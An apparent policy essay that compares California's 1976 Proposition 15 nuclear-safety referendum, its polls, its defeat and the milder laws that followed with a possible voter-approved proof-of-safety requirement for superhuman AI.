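California voters faced a similar choice about nuclear power on 8 June 1976, when they voted on Proposition 15. The measure would have made nuclear plants in the state depend on findings about their safety. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), the state legislature would have had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that tests on similar systems in actual operation had shown that the plants' safety systems worked. It would also have had to find that there was no reasonable chance of radioactive waste escaping and eventually harming California's land or people.

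Another condition concerned compensation rather than proof. Federal law limited compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, and that limit would have had to be removed so that victims could be fully compensated.

If the liability limit was still in place after one year, or the legislature had not decided after three years that the industry could reasonably be expected to meet the safety standards, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60% of capacity. If the conditions were still unmet after five years, output would have fallen by a further 10 percentage points each year. Environmental Law Reporter calculated that the measure, if it took full effect, would have prevented companies from starting any plants after June 1979 and closed the existing ones by June 1987. According to the official ballot summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, construction could have ended sooner,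 after one year, if the liability limit stayed.

The campaign was largely an argument about whether the measure was a safety rule or a halt to nuclear power. Supporters called it the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, while opponents called it the "Shutdown Initiative", according to *Special Report*, a newspaper article from the time. California then had three working nuclear plants, four under construction and 24 in planning. Supporters said the measure itself would not close any plants, since only the legislature could do that, and only if the industry failed to do its job safely. Opponents said the conditions were impossible to meet.

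The opponents were probably right about the liability limit. In December 1975, Congress had voted overwhelmingly to keep it. According to Environmental Law Reporter, repeal was unlikely and power companies would find it legally difficult to waive the limit. Existing plants could therefore have lost 40% of their capacity within a year, whatever the evidence on safety. The two-thirds rule was another obstacle, because 14 of the 40 state senators could have blocked a finding that the plants were safe.

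Some scientists also expected a long halt while people argued over the proof. In a letter asking colleagues to oppose the measure, five Stanford professors, including John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", predicted "endless litigation" about whether the industry had met the conditions (Ashley, Bloch and colleagues, 1976). They thought no power company in the state would invest in new nuclear projects until the Supreme Court had settled the legal questions, which might take many years. AI investors might likewise leave long before a regulator rejected anyone's proof.

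The letter also complained of "tremendous confusion", even about whether the measure was for or against nuclear energy. If voters could be that confused after months of campaigning, people who spend a few seconds on a poll question about superhuman AI may well not understand what a proof requirement would do.

### The polls and the result

The measure lost, with 1,950,430 votes in favour (32.5%) and 4,048,355 against (67.5%). In Mervin Field's California Poll from the week before the vote, 27% of 1,008 registered voters were in favour and 54% were against, according to a newspaper report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *California Trip* folder. Among those who had taken a side, 33% supported the measure, almost the same as its share of the vote.

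Knowing what voters thought before the campaign would be more useful, but the evidence is poor. *Nuclear Power*, a 1976 article in the Ann Arbor Sun, a Michigan newspaper, reports that many observers first predicted a close race. After California's supreme court struck down limits on campaign spending in April, observers expected the measure to lose by about 60% to 40%. These were forecasts, not polls, so they don't show that the "shutdown" argument, or the money behind it, reduced support. The opponents had $7 million available, compared with the supporters' $1 million.

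Pacific Gas and Electric, a power company that helped fund the opposition, explained the result in *California's Proposition 15*. According to the abstract, voters apparently thought the measure was too drastic, and the campaign against it stressed the consequences of closing existing plants, including higher costs and lost jobs. That explanation is plausible, although the company had an obvious interest in it. An AI developer could run a similar campaign by listing the medical research or jobs that a halt might put at risk.

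The threat to existing plants can't be the whole explanation, because that November voters in Oregon and Colorado rejected nearly identical measures that exempted those plants. Resources' *rule by referendum* reports that voters in Washington, Arizona, Ohio and Montana also rejected much stronger nuclear safety standards.

Arizona's measure lost despite gentler wording. The official summary of California's Proposition 15 began with what the measure "prohibits", while the ballot title in Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 200, Legislative Approval of Nuclear Facilities Initiative (1976)* described "allowing nuclear facilities to be built" when tests had demonstrated their safety and other conditions were met. The Arizona measure won just under 30% of the vote, slightly less than Proposition 15. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the wording, because Arizona's voters may have been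 more supportive of nuclear power to begin with.

### Voters who worried about safety but liked nuclear power

A simpler explanation for the defeat is that most people wanted nuclear power. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978) reviewed more than 100 surveys and found that about 60% of Americans supported nuclear energy in 1975 and 1976, while 23% opposed it. According to *Evaluating nuclear power*, a report by the research organisation RAND, two-thirds of Californians supported continued nuclear development and "accordingly voted against" the measure.

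If so, most voters seem to have treated Proposition 15 as a vote on nuclear power itself, rather than as a safety check that people who liked nuclear power could also support. In the surveys that Pacific Northwest Laboratory reviewed, about 65% thought that radioactive waste disposal was a major problem, yet only a third of Californian voters supported a measure that required proof about waste disposal. The two figures come from different populations, and Proposition 15 also had the liability condition, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that people who worry about a technology will vote for a rule that could stop it.

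A proof requirement for AI might do much better in a referendum than Proposition 15 did, because most Americans think AI is developing too fast, whereas most people in the 1970s wanted more nuclear power. Superhuman AI also doesn't exist yet, so nobody would lose a service they already use if companies stopped trying to build it. Opponents of Proposition 15 could warn of higher electricity bills, but opponents of an AI requirement would have to talk mostly about benefits people have never had, which voters might find easier to give up.

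It is also unclear whether better-informed voters would have decided differently. The RAND study summarized in *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) surveyed more than 1,000 adults in two stages. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, but how much they knew was almost unrelated to whether they liked nuclear power. Their views depended most on whether they thought radioactive waste was likely to harm future generations. By analogy, teaching people how AI works might do little to change their views on a proof requirement. But knowing how a reactor works is different from knowing that a ballot measure could close it, and the four-group experiment would test the second kind of knowledge.

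Proposition 15 can't replace that experiment because voters weren't randomly assigned to hear the word "shutdown", and almost everyone who followed the campaign must have heard both descriptions. The vote does show that opponents will call a proof requirement a halt, and that such a requirement can then lose badly. Polls that leave out this argument may therefore overestimate how much support would survive a campaign.

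### A milder law that lasted fifty years

On 2 June 1976, six days before the vote, California's legislature passed three bills of its own. Two barred companies from building new nuclear plants until the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing used fuel and a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The third required a study of whether to put reactors underground. Plants already running or substantially built were exempt.

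Voters who wanted some conditions on nuclear power but thought Proposition 15 went too far could now vote against it and rely on the new laws instead. Proposition 15 would have voided those laws, according to The Michigan Daily's *Cal. nixes nuclear control* (1976), so these voters had to oppose it to keep them. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll offered a similar middle choice, mandatory safeguards, which most voters preferred to a ban.

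Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills might have persuaded many undecided voters to reject Proposition 15. The California Poll gives some reason to doubt this. Field's interviewers appear to have finished on the day the bills passed, and decided voters were already split almost exactly as the final vote was. The roughly 19% who were undecided would have needed to split in about the same way to produce the final result. The bills may have had some effect earlier, if voters knew they were coming. Governor Edmund Brown, who signed the bills, credited Proposition 15 with their success, so the campaign got part of what it wanted despite losing.

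The milder law turned out to be very strict. Environmental Law Reporter pointed out at the time that the technology for reprocessing fuel was many years away, so the legislation could halt nuclear expansion. The US Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in 1983. The federal government still has nowhere to store used fuel permanently, and California still prohibits new plants (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). Nuclear power was already becoming more expensive in 1976, so companies might have built few plants anyway, but the law alone was enough to stop them.

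This law illustrates the equivalence argument. Legislators set a condition that the federal government could in principle have met within a few years, but nobody met it, and the halt lasted half a century. Proof that superhuman AI is safe could come sooner, since a good deal of the delay over nuclear waste came from disputes about where to put it, in addition to engineering problems. But it could also be harder, because researchers would have to predict the behaviour of something more capable than themselves.

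California's halt may also end before its condition is met. In August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to commission a study on partly lifting the ban. Penn reports that lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel than about reaching the state's 2045 target for clean electricity. A long halt on superhuman AI could end the same way if voters came to want what the AI might provide more than proof that it is safe.
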